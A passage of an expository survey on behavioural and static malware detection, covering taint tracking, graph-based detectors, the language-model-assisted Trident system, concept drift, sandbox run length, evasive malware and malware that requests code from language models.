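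This study examined privacy in popular apps, so it gives no detection rate for malware. It did show that labels can spread too far. The number that identifies a phone's subscriber begins with country and network codes, which Android uses for many unrelated settings. Labelling the subscriber number therefore led to a great deal of harmless data being labelled too, and the researchers had to drop the number as a source.

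### Influence without copying

The propagation rules above cover data that a program copies or computes with. But data can also influence which branch a program takes, and the branch taken can reveal the data. Cavallaro and colleagues argue that this makes taint tracking unreliable against malware whose author expects it.

Suppose a program sets a marker to "yes" if a phone number begins with 5 and to "no" otherwise. The marker now reveals something about the number, but the rules give it no label because both words are fixed values in the program. Ordinary software does this too, including the Windows routine that converts key presses into characters. Yin and colleagues found that their labels disappeared in that routine, and they had to write an exception just for it.

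An obvious remedy is to add a rule that whatever a program sets as a result of a choice also inherits the labels of the data that determined the choice. But nearly everything a program does follows from some choice. Cavallaro and colleagues discuss a detector for bots, which are infected computers that take orders over the network. It raises an alarm when data from the network determines a sensitive action, such as which file the program opens. A harmless weather program might download data and save it under one name if it is text and another if it is a picture. Under the extra rule, the downloaded data determines the file name, so the detector raises an alarm. It would also raise one for a program that checks whether a download is intact before saving it. Developers of trusted software can mark such cases as harmless, but nobody can rely on a malware author to do so honestly.

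The extra rule also misses some influence. Suppose the marker starts as "no" and the program changes it to "yes" only if the number begins with 5. If the number begins with 7, the program never touches the marker, so the marker never receives a label. Yet a marker that is still "no" shows that the number does not begin with 5. A tracker that follows only the instructions that run cannot record this influence. It would have to work out what the program would have changed on the path it did not take. Cavallaro and colleagues consider it infeasible to do this accurately for ordinary Windows programs, which come without source code and may calculate the addresses they write to as they run.

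The remaining option is to assume, cautiously, that anything a suspicious program sends out may depend on anything it has read. This misses no data flow, but it makes tracking data inside the program pointless. A messaging app that reads the address book and later checks for an update would count as having sent the contacts, and every program that communicates over the network would look like a bot.

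### What the defenders reply

Yin and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They point out that a program can hide what it does with data after reading it, but Panorama still records that it read the data, and reading a password typed into another program is suspicious in itself. This is a good reply for Panorama's first policy. It does not help with the second, under which programs may read documents and web pages but not pass them on, or with the contacts example if the user has allowed the app to read the address book.

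Yin and colleagues added that they knew of no malware that broke the labels in this way. That was a reason to use the method in 2007, though it didn't show that the method would keep working. They planned to fill the gap with static analysis, which can examine the branches a program did not take. Enck and colleagues similarly suggest that static analysis might find code that goes out of its way to pass on data through branches, which they consider a sign of bad intent in itself. Because both proposals rely on static analysis, they bring back the weakness to packing and obfuscation that dynamic analysis was supposed to remove.

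*MalFlows* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a static Android detector that treats every condition in an app's code as a sink, so it records which kinds of data the app's choices depend on. It does not label everything that follows from a choice, which avoids producing too many labels. A trained classifier uses this evidence together with other data flows. In apps from 2018 to 2022, 43,512 conditions in malware depended on network information, against 6,690 in harmless apps. However, because the detector never runs the app, adding code that never executes could in principle change its counts.

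Wüchner and colleagues in effect accepted the cautious assumption and examined how much a detector can do without looking inside a program. They treated each process as a single point in a graph and recorded only the total bytes that flowed between it and files, network connections, registry entries and other processes. Choices hidden inside the program make no difference to these totals. If a program reads 4,000 bytes from a file, the graph gains an arrow from the file to the program with weight 4,000, and further reads add to that weight.

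The detector describes each process by a few statistics. One is the share of its outgoing data that goes to files, which is high for ransomware because it rewrites a user's documents. Another measures how evenly the outgoing data is spread. If a process sends shares $s_1,\dots,s_k$ of its data to $k$ destinations, the measure is

$$-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\log s_i .$$

A virus that writes the same 50 kilobytes into each of four programs scores 1, the maximum. A program that writes 97% of its data to one file and 1% to each of three others scores about 0.12. Other statistics measure how central the process is in the whole graph, for instance how often it lies on the shortest path between two other points.

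On 6,994 malicious and 513 harmless programs, the detector caught 98.01% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 0.48%. When Wüchner and colleagues replaced all the byte counts with 1, it caught just as much malware but the false-positive rate rose to 0.85%, so the byte counts helped reduce false positives. Both false-positive rates are probably too low. More than a thousand of the 1,654 harmless examples were standard Windows processes that happened to be running at the time, and the same processes probably appeared in both the training and the test data.

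The detection rate also depends on whether the detector has seen the malware's family before. When the researchers left a family out of the training data and tested on it, the detector caught 73.68% on average. It did well against rewritten code, catching 96 of 101 variants of a trojan known for obfuscation, but the researchers do not say whether these variants were absent from the training data.

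They also tested changes to the behaviour itself by shuffling, repeating and inserting calls in the recorded logs of 200 programs. As the changes increased, an n-gram detector deteriorated quickly, and the graph detector much more slowly. Reordering calls doesn't change the byte totals, but inserting calls can add new arrows or increase existing weights. The researchers edited the logs and not the programs, so it is unknown whether working malware could have produced those traces. In a follow-up paper, *Leveraging Compression-based Graph Mining for Behavior-based Malware Detection*, Wüchner, Cisłak and colleagues replaced the hand-picked statistics with patterns that a compression algorithm finds in the graphs of known malware.

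## Do behavioural detectors catch what static detectors miss?

A behavioural detector can be less accurate than a static one and still be useful if it catches malware that the static one misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 60 of the same 1,000 malicious files. If they miss the same 60, running both catches no more than running one. If they have no misses in common, together they catch all 1,000, but their false alarms also add up unless there is a way to settle disagreements.

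The most direct recent evidence comes from Saul and colleagues, who tested both the whole of Trident and its parts separately.

### How Trident reaches a verdict

Saul and colleagues created Trident's rules by giving the language model Gemini 3 Pro the sandbox report on one malicious program at a time and asking which behaviours set that program apart from harmless software. For each behaviour, the model wrote a rule, a short query that can be run on any report. It produced 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs.

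Many of the rules were poor. In one case, the model classified a harmless, properly signed program as malicious, partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which control how its web traffic is routed. The researchers had the model turn this judgement into a rule, which flagged 158 (2.3%) of 7,006 harmless programs. A single report doesn't show how many harmless programs do the same thing, but anyone with a collection of reports on harmless programs can find out by running the rule on them. Saul and colleagues kept a rule only if it flagged none of the 7,006 harmless programs, matched the program it came from, and ran without frequent errors or long delays. This left 8,648 rules, about 62% of the originals.

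Since the model wrote rules for each program separately, many describe the same behaviour. The researchers therefore grouped rules with similar names, which gave 2,396 groups, and counted how many groups matched each program. The rules classify a program as "harmless" if it matches no groups, "uncertain" if it matches one to six, and "malicious" if it matches more than six. When the system is used without the static classifier, the language model classifies uncertain programs from their reports.

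Trident adds a static classifier built from decision trees, much like the one that Joyce and colleagues trained. If the classifier and the rules agree, Trident accepts their verdict. Otherwise, the language model reads the report and casts a third vote. If the rules are uncertain and the other two disagree, the vote is tied and the static classifier's score decides the verdict. The classifier normally needs a score of 0.983 out of 1 to label a program malicious. In a tie, this threshold rises to 0.99 if the language model voted harmless and falls to 0.5 if it voted malicious.

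For example, suppose a program matches three groups of rules and gets a static score of 0.7. The rules give an uncertain result and the static classifier labels the program harmless, so the language model classifies it using the report. If the language model also labels it harmless, the program passes. If its label is malicious, there is a tie, and Trident flags the program because 0.7 is above 0.5. The tie-break decided only 1.2% of cases.

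### What the combination caught

Saul and colleagues started from BODMAS, a public collection of timestamped Windows programs, and downloaded sandbox reports from VirusTotal for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless files. They removed the fields that VirusTotal computes from the file itself, so that the reports described only behaviour. They trained every detector on files from September 2019 or earlier and tested it on files from the following twelve months. The table gives averages over those months. Neurlux, described earlier, is a neural network that processes a report much like a text.

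| Detector | Evidence used | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static classifier | File | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | File | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Neurlux | Report | 92.5% | 0.97% |
| Rules alone (any match counts) | Report | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules with language model | Report | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | Both | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The rules with the language model detected as much malware as the static classifier but raised more than twice as many false alarms, so replacing static analysis with them would have made the results worse. The combination, Trident, did better than either. In the company imagined earlier, with 1,000,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious files, the static classifier would raise 936 correct and 1,000 false alarms. Trident would raise 964 correct and 300 false alarms, so about three quarters of its alarms would be correct.

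These figures also show that the two methods miss different files. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the static classifier misses 64 and Trident misses 36. Trident passes every file that the static classifier labels harmless and that matches no behavioural rule, so at most 36 of the 64 files matched no rule and at least 28 matched one.

The test has some limitations. Trident's false-positive rate is based on only about ten wrongly flagged files among some 34,000 harmless programs in the twelve months. VirusTotal had usable reports for 87% of the malicious files in the original collection but only 53% of the harmless ones, and the harmless programs without reports may differ from those that had them. Saul and colleagues also chose settings, such as the threshold of six groups, using data from October 2019, one of the twelve test months.

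### Concept drift

Malware changes over time, so a detector trained once gradually becomes less accurate, a problem called concept drift. Part of the drift comes from new families, which are sets of malicious programs that share code or an origin. The rest comes from new versions of families the detector already knows. Saul and colleagues reported the two separately for each of twelve months. The table shows the share of malware that each method missed in five of those months.

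| Month | Malware from new families | Known families missed: static | Known families missed: rules with model | New families missed: static | New families missed: rules with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 50.3% | 24.1% |
| January 2020 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 34.4% | 14.1% |
| April 2020 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
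| September 2020 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 3.4% | 27.0% | 16.8% |

The rules with the language model missed less malware from new families in eleven of the twelve months. For example, the Fynloski family first appeared in January 2020, four months after training. The static classifier gave one Fynloski file a score of 0.36, well below the threshold, but several rules matched the file because it behaved like malware from three older families. The monthly figures for new families are noisy, however, because the early months have only about a hundred such files each.

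For the first eight months, the static classifier was still slightly better overall, because few files came from new families. Then it declined sharply. Saul and colleagues say the rules held steady because they did better on new families, but judging by the paper's figures, new versions of known families seem to have mattered more. In September 2020, the static classifier missed about 17% of all malware, while the rules with the language model missed about 5%. Known families account for roughly 10 points of that 12-point difference.

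Saul and colleagues suggest that the rules held up better because a file's static features change easily, even during routine updates, while inventing a new way to survive a restart or hide files takes more work. But evidence about behaviour does not protect a detector from drift by itself. Neurlux and two simpler classifiers trained on the same sandbox reports also declined. Neurlux was slightly ahead of the rules for the first six months and behind them for the last six. The researchers think the rules also benefit from the language model's general knowledge of software, which makes it less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, but they did not test this separately.

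Static detectors also age at different rates. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 static detectors on the same data and tested them on files collected five years later. Detectors that used expert-designed features aged much better than most neural networks that read the raw bytes. Trident's static classifier uses expert-designed features, yet it still declined within a year on BODMAS. The rate of ageing evidently depends on the collection as well as the method, and Trident's advantage over time was measured on only one year of one collection.

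The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the detector. Saul and colleagues retrained the static classifier every month after adding correct labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files. This raised its detection rate from 93.6% to 95.8%, close to Trident's 96.4%. They present Trident as a way to avoid the cost of expert labelling. But in this collection, 1% is only about 70 files a month, while Trident needs a sandbox report on every file. An organisation that can label that many files might reasonably prefer retraining. Trident would still have fewer false alarms, and it can show an analyst which behaviours led to most of its alarms.

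### Malware that left little to judge

Saul and colleagues found that most of the reports on malware the rules had missed contained very little. In all seven sandboxes, the median report was much shorter for missed programs than for detected ones. Some of the missed programs had crashed soon after starting. Others may have been evasive malware, which withholds its harmful behaviour when it appears to be under analysis.

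A rule can match only events that the sandbox recorded. If a program would have stolen passwords but crashed after two seconds, its report contains no theft for a rule to match. The language model has the same problem because it reads the same report. The static classifier does not, because it examines the file, which is the same whether or not the program runs properly. The rules and the static classifier complement each other because the rules catch new malware that behaves like old malware, and the classifier catches malware that did nothing noticeable in the sandbox.

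It also means that better rules alone would probably not catch most of the missed files. The sandbox would first have to trigger more of their behaviour.

### A check on malware from 2026

BODMAS is several years older than Gemini 3, whose training data extends to January 2025. The model may have seen published analyses of the malware in the test, so its rules could rely partly on what it remembered. To check this, Saul and colleagues collected reports on 4,896 malicious programs that first appeared in 2026, drawn evenly from 520 families. A slightly newer version of Gemini, with the same training cut-off, wrote rules from the reports on 4,307 of these programs. Saul and colleagues discarded the bad rules as before and tested the others on the remaining 589 programs.

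The rules detected 93.9% of the 589, nearly the same as the 94.2% that rules alone detected on BODMAS. This is good evidence that the model can write rules that detect malware that was not in its training data.

The check covers less than the main experiment. It counted any match with any rule as a detection, a standard that had produced a false-positive rate of 1.6% on BODMAS. The researchers could not obtain new harmless files, so they have no false-positive rate for 2026 and had to filter the new rules with the old harmless programs. A behaviour that no harmless program showed in 2019 may be common in harmless software today. The researchers also did not test how the rules age, since the programs used to write the rules and those used to test them came from the same period. They report no result on 2026 malware for the full combination, which includes the static classifier and the vote.

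### Does this carry over to deliberate edits?

Saul and colleagues tested how detectors cope with change over time and did not edit any files to fool them. Some of the drift in their data may come from malware authors trying to escape detection. Earlier research they cite found that developers often submit early versions of their malware to public scanners and revise them until no scanner flags them. But the data do not show which files changed for that reason, or whether their behaviour stayed the same.

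An edit that leaves the execution trace unchanged can still affect Trident through the static classifier's vote. That classifier's score also breaks ties, which were rare on ordinary files but could be more common among files edited to lower the score.

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) edited 700 malicious files in ways that preserve behaviour and tested them against a series of detectors. Their system resembles the one in *SLIFER*, with signatures first, then a static classifier and finally Nebula. They counted an attack on a file as successful if any of several edited versions got through, which is a demanding standard for the defender.

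The signatures again provided most of the protection. In the most resistant version of the system, they stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. Nebula helped only a little, and only when trained on all 67,611 available reports. A version trained on 3,373 reports stopped almost none of the files that got past the first two stages.

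This counts against the idea that a behavioural stage will catch whatever edited malware gets past the static one. It doesn't contradict the earlier argument about traces, because Nebula might have missed the original files too. Some effect of the edits might instead have reached Nebula, as happened in *SLIFER*, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Ponte and colleagues argue that Nebula's weakness reflects the state of the art rather than their choice of detector. That may be true of neural networks trained on emulator reports. Trident's rules work on reports from other sandboxes, most of them more detailed than an emulator's. These rules detected far more malware than Nebula did in *SLIFER*, though on different files. Nobody has yet tested such rules on edited files.

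How easily a system can be evaded also depends on how it chooses which files to run. To save time, several versions of Ponte and colleagues' system run a file only if the static classifier's confidence is low. An attacker can therefore avoid the behavioural stage by getting the classifier to label a file harmless with high confidence. The researchers found that the versions that skipped the most files were easier to evade. The system that resisted edits best ran every file that the first two stages had not flagged.

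### A large study that favoured static features

Not every comparison has found that adding behavioural features helps. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) collected 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 harmless ones. They trained the same kind of classifier on static features, on dynamic features and on both together.

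They report an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They also tested the classifiers on 18,000 files from 1,500 families that were not in the training data, and on 16,500 files that antivirus products had flagged without naming a family. Both sets contained only malware, so these tests could measure detection rates but not false-positive rates.

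| Features | F1 score, known families | Known families detected completely | Detection rate, new families | Detection rate, unnamed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.957 | 242 of 670 | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| Dynamic | 0.926 | 465 of 670 | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| Both | 0.948 | 450 of 670 | 90.8% | 98.5% |

Adding dynamic features to static ones made the classifier slightly worse on known families. Dambra and colleagues explain that extra features can add more noise than information. They conclude that anyone who only wants to detect known families should think carefully about whether dynamic features are worth using, since they take much longer to collect.

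The results varied by malware family and type. The dynamic classifier detected every file in 465 families, almost twice as many as the static one, but it missed some other families entirely. Its advantage was clearest where files vary more than behaviour does. Viruses, for example, attach their code to harmless programs, so two files infected by the same virus can look very different. The static classifier detected 88.5% of viruses and the dynamic one 93.9%. The static classifier did better on spyware, detecting 97.2% compared with the dynamic one's 82.9%.

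About 22% of the malware used a recognisable packer, but the static classifier did no worse on families in which packing was common. Dambra and colleagues think this is because common packers leave enough recognisable bytes in the file for static detection, as Aghakhani and colleagues had found. Dambra's group adds that custom packers, which their tools could not identify, may have hidden some of the malware the classifier missed.

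On new families, the result agrees with Trident's. Static features lost much of their accuracy, dynamic features lost little, and the combination did best. But this depended on the training data. The dynamic classifier needed examples from many families before it overtook the static one. When the researchers trained on a smaller, uneven sample in which many families had only one file, the combined classifier detected just 63.7% of malware from new families, compared with 65.3% for static features alone and 85.5% for dynamic features alone. Putting all the features into one classifier can therefore make detection worse. Trident keeps its methods separate and combines their results by vote, which may partly explain why it gained more from combining them.

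Kaya and colleagues object to the choice of files in this study. The harmless ones came from a moderated software repository, and 93% of the malicious ones were flagged by at least 20 antivirus products. Few of the files were borderline cases, on which antivirus products disagree. A behavioural detector in real use meets many of these, because earlier checks have already dealt with the easy files. When Kaya and colleagues dropped the borderline files from the test of a behavioural detector they had trained in a sandbox and were testing there, its detection rate rose from 93.2% to 96.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%, halving the share of malware it missed. The effect was larger in their tests on data from people's own computers.

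The objection is sound, but it does not show that dynamic features would have beaten static features on harder files. Kaya and colleagues did not have the files behind most of their endpoint data, so they could not compare static and dynamic detectors on them. Malware that 20 products already recognise probably favours static features, since many of those products look for known bytes. But Dambra and colleagues also left out malware that did little or nothing in the sandbox, which favoured dynamic features. Trident's rules missed this kind of malware.

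### Android apps sent to online scanners

These studies all tested research systems. Commercial products may use behaviour differently, and one study that looked into this got a poor result. In *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) submitted altered Android apps to VirusTotal. For one experiment, they prepared the apps so that a detector should have to run them to recognise them as malicious. Running an app would normally also leave a record on a server the researchers controlled.

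Over seven days, the server received 50,543 requests from 251 internet addresses, which the researchers traced to 49 organisations or sites. Most of the activity took place within a day of submission. Only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal, Ikarus, flagged the apps that week. Dr. Web's and Tencent's sandboxes, which are connected to VirusTotal, analysed the apps, but the two companies' engines did not flag them.

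It is hard to say how many of the 49 ran the apps. Meng and colleagues found signs that some scanners extract web addresses from a file and visit them without running it, which would also produce requests. In a second experiment designed to reduce this problem, requests came from only two addresses, and no engine flagged the apps. The count could also be too low, because a sandbox without internet access would leave no record on the server. The researchers acknowledge that they can confirm some dynamic analysis took place but cannot show that a given company did none.

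Whatever the companies observed, it had led to almost no public detections a week later. This may be because a company's sandbox and its engine on VirusTotal do not share results promptly, or because the sandboxes recorded the behaviour but did not judge it malicious.

In the AV-Comparatives test described earlier, by contrast, Windows products stopped most of the malware that had got past their scans. Those products were installed on the machine where the malware ran and could act on what it did there. An engine on VirusTotal only returns a verdict on a submitted file, so the file's behaviour in a sandbox elsewhere does not affect that verdict unless the company passes the results on to the engine.

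## How much of a program's behaviour does one run reveal?

A dynamic detector can assess only what a program does while the sandbox is recording. Most of the malware that Trident's rules missed had left nearly empty reports. How much a run reveals depends partly on its length, but more on whether the sandbox contains what the program needs or is waiting for.

### Two measures of coverage

The number of system calls is a poor measure of how much of a program's behaviour a sandbox run reveals. Ransomware that encrypts 10,000 files makes a huge number of calls but repeats the same behaviour. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) therefore also counted basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run together, in *Does Every Second Count?* When a block runs for the first time, the program is probably doing something new.

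They used these blocks to measure coverage in two ways. Relative coverage is the share of the code executed in a full run that the sandbox had seen by a given moment. Absolute coverage is the share of all the program's code that ran at all. If $B(t)$ is the number of different blocks that have run by time $t$, $T$ is the end of the run and $N$ is the number of blocks in the whole program, then

$$\text{relative coverage at } t=\frac{B(t)}{B(T)},\qquad \text{absolute coverage}=\frac{B(T)}{N}.$$

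Relative coverage always reaches 100% by the end of a run, even if the program crashed after doing almost nothing. A high value early in the run means the rest of that run added little. It does not measure how much of the program never ran.

### What 100,000 programs did in fifteen minutes

Küchler and colleagues collected 86,019 malicious and 14,014 harmless Windows programs from VirusTotal over about six months, ending in May 2020. They ran the malware on the day it first appeared on VirusTotal, when its servers were most likely to be online. Each program ran for up to 15 minutes on an emulated machine with an internet connection and a simulated user. If a program wrote a new file and launched it, the 15-minute limit restarted.

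Like Severi and colleagues, they recorded each run and replayed it later to log every block the program executed. Measuring how much code had not run is harder. To do this, they saved the program's memory just before it ended, when most packers would have restored the hidden code. They then used a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions, to find the remaining blocks.

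About 72% of the malware that ran properly finished within two minutes, and about 15% was still running after fifteen. The first two minutes covered 98% of the blocks of code that ran in the full fifteen, and the last five added only 0.2%. Even among programs that ran for the full fifteen minutes, over 90% of the blocks appeared in the first minute. These programs kept making system calls at a steady rate, but mostly from code that had already run.

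Absolute coverage was much lower, at 21.6% overall and mostly between 10% and 40%. In a program of 10,000 blocks that matched these averages, about 2,160 blocks would run in fifteen minutes, about 2,117 of them within the first two. The other thirteen minutes would add about 43 blocks, and about 7,840 would not run.

Those 7,840 blocks may contain nothing malicious. The harmless programs averaged only 24% coverage, since ordinary software also contains code for errors that did not occur and options that nobody chose. Low absolute coverage is therefore not a sign of evasion. A detector can also recognise malware without seeing most of the program, as long as it sees the right part.

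The researchers tested this with a classifier that used system calls from 6,000 malicious and 1,500 harmless programs, all of which ran for at least five minutes. Given only the first minute, it scored a random malicious program above a random harmless one 96.8% of the time. Using the first ten minutes did not improve this figure (96.6%), and the fifth minute alone gave 91.0%. However, the same malware families appeared in the training and test data, so one minute may still be too little to recognise a new family.

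The study also covers only programs that showed some activity, because Küchler and colleagues discarded about a tenth of the samples for making too few calls or running too few blocks. They could not rule out that some of the remaining malware had detected the emulator and run harmless code instead, which would count as a successful run. The emulator also slowed programs by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7, so a faster sandbox might run the same code in less than two minutes.

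A company that wants a list of servers to block may need to run malware for much longer than one that only wants to know whether a file is malicious. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rossow and others that ran malware for up to an hour and found that only 23.6% of the network addresses it contacted appeared in the first five minutes.

### How long sandboxes wait

To find out how long commercial sandboxes run a file, Küchler and colleagues wrote a harmless program that contacted their server every 10 seconds. They submitted it to VirusTotal and other online services, and 32 sandboxes ran it over the following month. Of these, 23 ran it once, for 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Five ran it several times, for 2 to 3 minutes each time. The other four also stopped within about 3 minutes but shortened the program's pauses, so more of it ran in that time. The survey could not detect sandboxes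 without internet access.

Academic researchers have run programs in sandboxes for anything from 30 seconds to an hour, and Küchler and colleagues found that they rarely explained the choice. Most of these times are reasonable for seeing what a program will do in a given sandbox, although a 30-second run may end too early.

A newer study supports a slightly longer run. In *The rhythm of execution*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured when malware revealed new intelligence, such as evidence of attack techniques listed in the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. They analysed 111,747 samples and obtained over 90% of the useful intelligence within three minutes, according to a news release on the study, *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection* (Higher Education Press, 2026).

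Wang and colleagues then used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare events, to estimate the chance of learning more by running a sample for longer. It was 0.092 after three minutes and 0.074 after five. The release also gives a figure of 0.056 after ten minutes and recommends running samples for three to five. More than tripling the run from three minutes to ten therefore reduces the chance by only about two fifths. There is no obvious point at which a run has revealed everything, so when to stop depends on whether the machine would be better used on another file.

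### Why a longer run may show nothing new

A program $p$ produces a trace $T(p,e)$ in environment $e$. A longer run gives $p$ more time in $e$, but it will not reveal behaviour that depends on something $e$ will never provide.

For example, Küchler and colleagues found that Blackmoon, a family of malware that targets bank customers, tries to insert its code into certain other programs, which vary between samples. None of those programs was running in their sandbox, so the malware stopped. Extending the run by an hour would not have changed that, but starting one of the programs might have.

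A dead server has a similar effect, but the server or its operator may become active later, so running the malware again next week can reveal more than running it longer today. Malware may also be waiting for user input. At least 20% of the malicious programs that ran for the full fifteen minutes used a graphical interface, and some of these may have been waiting for a click or an entry that the simulated user never made.

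Running malware for longer does help when it delays its behaviour. Küchler and colleagues found that 14% of the malicious programs in their study used Windows to pause themselves at least once, but most of the pauses were short. Only 3.1% of the malware paused for more than three minutes in total. They estimate that a sandbox that doesn't skip the pauses will miss 2% to 3% of malware because of them. Skipping the pauses solves much of the problem, although malware can also delay itself in ways that are harder to skip.

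Other programs fail because a component is missing or the version of Windows is wrong. *SoK*, a guide to using malware sandboxes by Alrawi, Wong and colleagues, cites a study of 1.6 million samples in which up to 62% showed no activity in the sandbox. That is far more than the tenth that Küchler and colleagues discarded, which suggests the inactive share depends heavily on the sandbox, the samples and what the researchers count as activity. *MLRan* (2025), a study of ransomware behaviour, recommends setting a minimum amount of activity for a successful run and reporting how many samples reach it. Otherwise, a detector's results may mix malware it failed to recognise with malware that did nothing during the run.

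Evasive malware also produces a report with little in it, because it is designed to hide its behaviour during analysis. It can be impossible to tell from the report alone whether a program was evasive, broken or harmless.

### How common is evasive malware?

Estimates from published studies differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things. The largest of these studies, *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021), analysed 183,340 Windows programs. Its tool recognises 53 publicly documented techniques for detecting or hindering dynamic analysis, and counters many of them so that the program keeps running, for instance by giving it false information about the machine.

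| Malware | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, Symantec, cited by Küchler and colleagues | Refused to run in a virtual machine | 18% |
| 2016, Maffia and colleagues | Used at least one known evasive technique | 32.0% |
| 2018, Maffia and colleagues | Used at least one known evasive technique | 29.8% |
| 2020, Maffia and colleagues | Used at least one known evasive technique | 40.4% |
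| Earlier studies cited by Dambra and colleagues | Used at least one evasive technique | 40% to 80% |

A program can use one of these techniques without withholding harmful behaviour. Maffia and colleagues also found at least one of the techniques in 8.4% of harmless programs, which have ordinary reasons to check the machine they run on. To see which techniques changed what malware did, the researchers ran samples with and without the countermeasures. For the four most common techniques, 92% of the samples behaved the same either way, so the researchers left these four out of their figures. They kept two others, although about a quarter of the samples using one and a third of those using the other also behaved the same. The 40.4% therefore includes some malware that would have run normally in an unprotected sandbox. It also leaves out any malware whose technique was not yet publicly known.

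When malware does react to a check, the sandbox can miss much of its behaviour. Maffia and colleagues looked at actions with visible effects, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. In nearly three quarters of the malware, about 10% of these actions came before the first evasive technique and 77% after the last. Malware that stopped at the check would therefore leave little for a detector to analyse. Some of this pattern is expected, since programs tend to check their surroundings early and do most of their work afterwards.

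Evasion also has a drawback for the attacker. Checks for virtual machines became rarer between 2016 and 2020. Maffia and colleagues suggest that this is because many companies now run their real servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoids them would miss valuable victims. Alrawi and colleagues mention a defence that exploits this drawback by giving ordinary computers some features of a sandbox, in the hope that evasive malware will avoid them.

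The latest of these yearly figures is from 2020. Defenders most need to know what share of current malware would hide from a particular sandbox, and none of the figures measures that.

### Malware that gets its code from a language model

Some newer malware makes runs harder to repeat because it requests code or instructions from a language model while it is running, so part of what it will do is not in the file. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported the first examples the group had found. One of them, PROMPTSTEAL, requests commands that collect documents and information about the computer, runs them and sends the results to the attacker. APT28, which the Russian government backs, used it against Ukraine. Another, PROMPTFLUX, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code, but it was still experimental and could not yet compromise a victim's device.

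The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 described HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini for the code that downloads and starts its next stage. Google judged that it was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group. The May 2026 edition examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a model a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes the model returns. The same edition said that many uses of AI to disguise malware were still experimental. That assessment may be out of date, since the November 2026 edition is titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

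PROMPTFLUX mainly changes how its code looks, and dynamic analysis should withstand that kind of change. With PROMPTSTEAL, the model's answer determines which commands run. That answer is part of the environment $e$ and may differ each time the model receives the same request, so two runs of the same file can produce different traces even on identical machines.

*A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a review of AI in threat intelligence, describes sandbox analysis as controlled and repeatable, but says its results depend on the environment that produced them. For malware of this kind, the environment includes a model that a third party runs and can change or switch off. Google says it disabled the accounts and other assets behind several of these programs. That protects victims, but a sandbox that runs the same file afterwards may record only a failed request. A recording like those of Severi and colleagues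 would preserve the model's response from the original run, but not the other responses it might have produced.

Much of the behaviour may still be recognisable. PROMPTSTEAL can collect documents with many different commands, but it has to read them and send them somewhere. A detector that looks for those effects should work better than one that looks for a command's exact text. The request to the model is also visible, although plenty of harmless software now makes such requests. None of Google's reports includes a test of how well behavioural detectors work on these programs.

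### Making the sandbox more convincing

The easiest remedy is to make the sandbox resemble a computer that somebody uses. Alrawi and colleagues measured how much this might help with 1,471 samples from eight malware families. They prepared one sandbox with 18 extra programs, 280 fake documents, saved passwords and other traces of use, and a script that moved the mouse and pressed keys. The other had little more than default settings. Both ran each sample for up to two minutes and shortened long pauses.

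The researchers knew from the malware's code and from manual analysis what each family should do, so they could check how much of it each sample did. Expected file activity appeared 1.6 times as often in the prepared sandbox as in the default one, contact with malicious servers 4.5 times as often, and registry activity 4.6 times as often. A marker that some malware creates to stop a second copy of itself from starting appeared 11.3 times as often. That figure is so large partly because the default sandbox recorded the marker for only two families.

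The preparation accounts for only part of these gains. The prepared sandbox was VMRay, a commercial product that observes the program from outside the virtual machine, and the other was Cuckoo. Because the experiment compares two complete systems, it cannot separate the effect of the documents and simulated user from the effect of VMRay's better-hidden recorder.

Even in the prepared sandbox, many samples never contacted a malicious server. About 95% of the Amadey samples did, but only 47.5% of the Agent Tesla samples and 26.5% of the Formbook samples. Defences against analysis stopped 70.5% of the Formbook samples from running. BlackNET did nearly as badly because 72% of its samples crashed, owing to missing components and incompatibility with Windows 10.

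A report can also look reasonably full but lack the most useful evidence. In the default sandbox, 71% of samples from the Ponystealer family made their usual registry changes, but only 35.5% contacted a malicious server. Alrawi and colleagues explain that the malware had detected the virtual machine. Requiring a minimum level of activity, as *MLRan* recommends, would not necessarily catch such a partial run.

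Another approach is to give evasive malware false information as it runs, as a tool by Maffia and colleagues did. Dambra and colleagues used a version of that tool to compare static and dynamic features. On 1,000 samples that used evasive techniques, it lengthened runs by 125% on average, so a two-minute run would take about four and a half minutes. The tool also did not work with 64-bit Windows programs, so Dambra and colleagues had to leave them out.

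### More environments and real hardware

If one environment lacks what a program needs, another may have it. Alrawi and colleagues describe a study that ran each sample on twelve machines at once, varying the installed software, language settings, user privileges and recording method. Another study set up eight computers that seemed to belong to different people, such as a doctor, a politician and a gamer, to see what the malware's operators would do with each.

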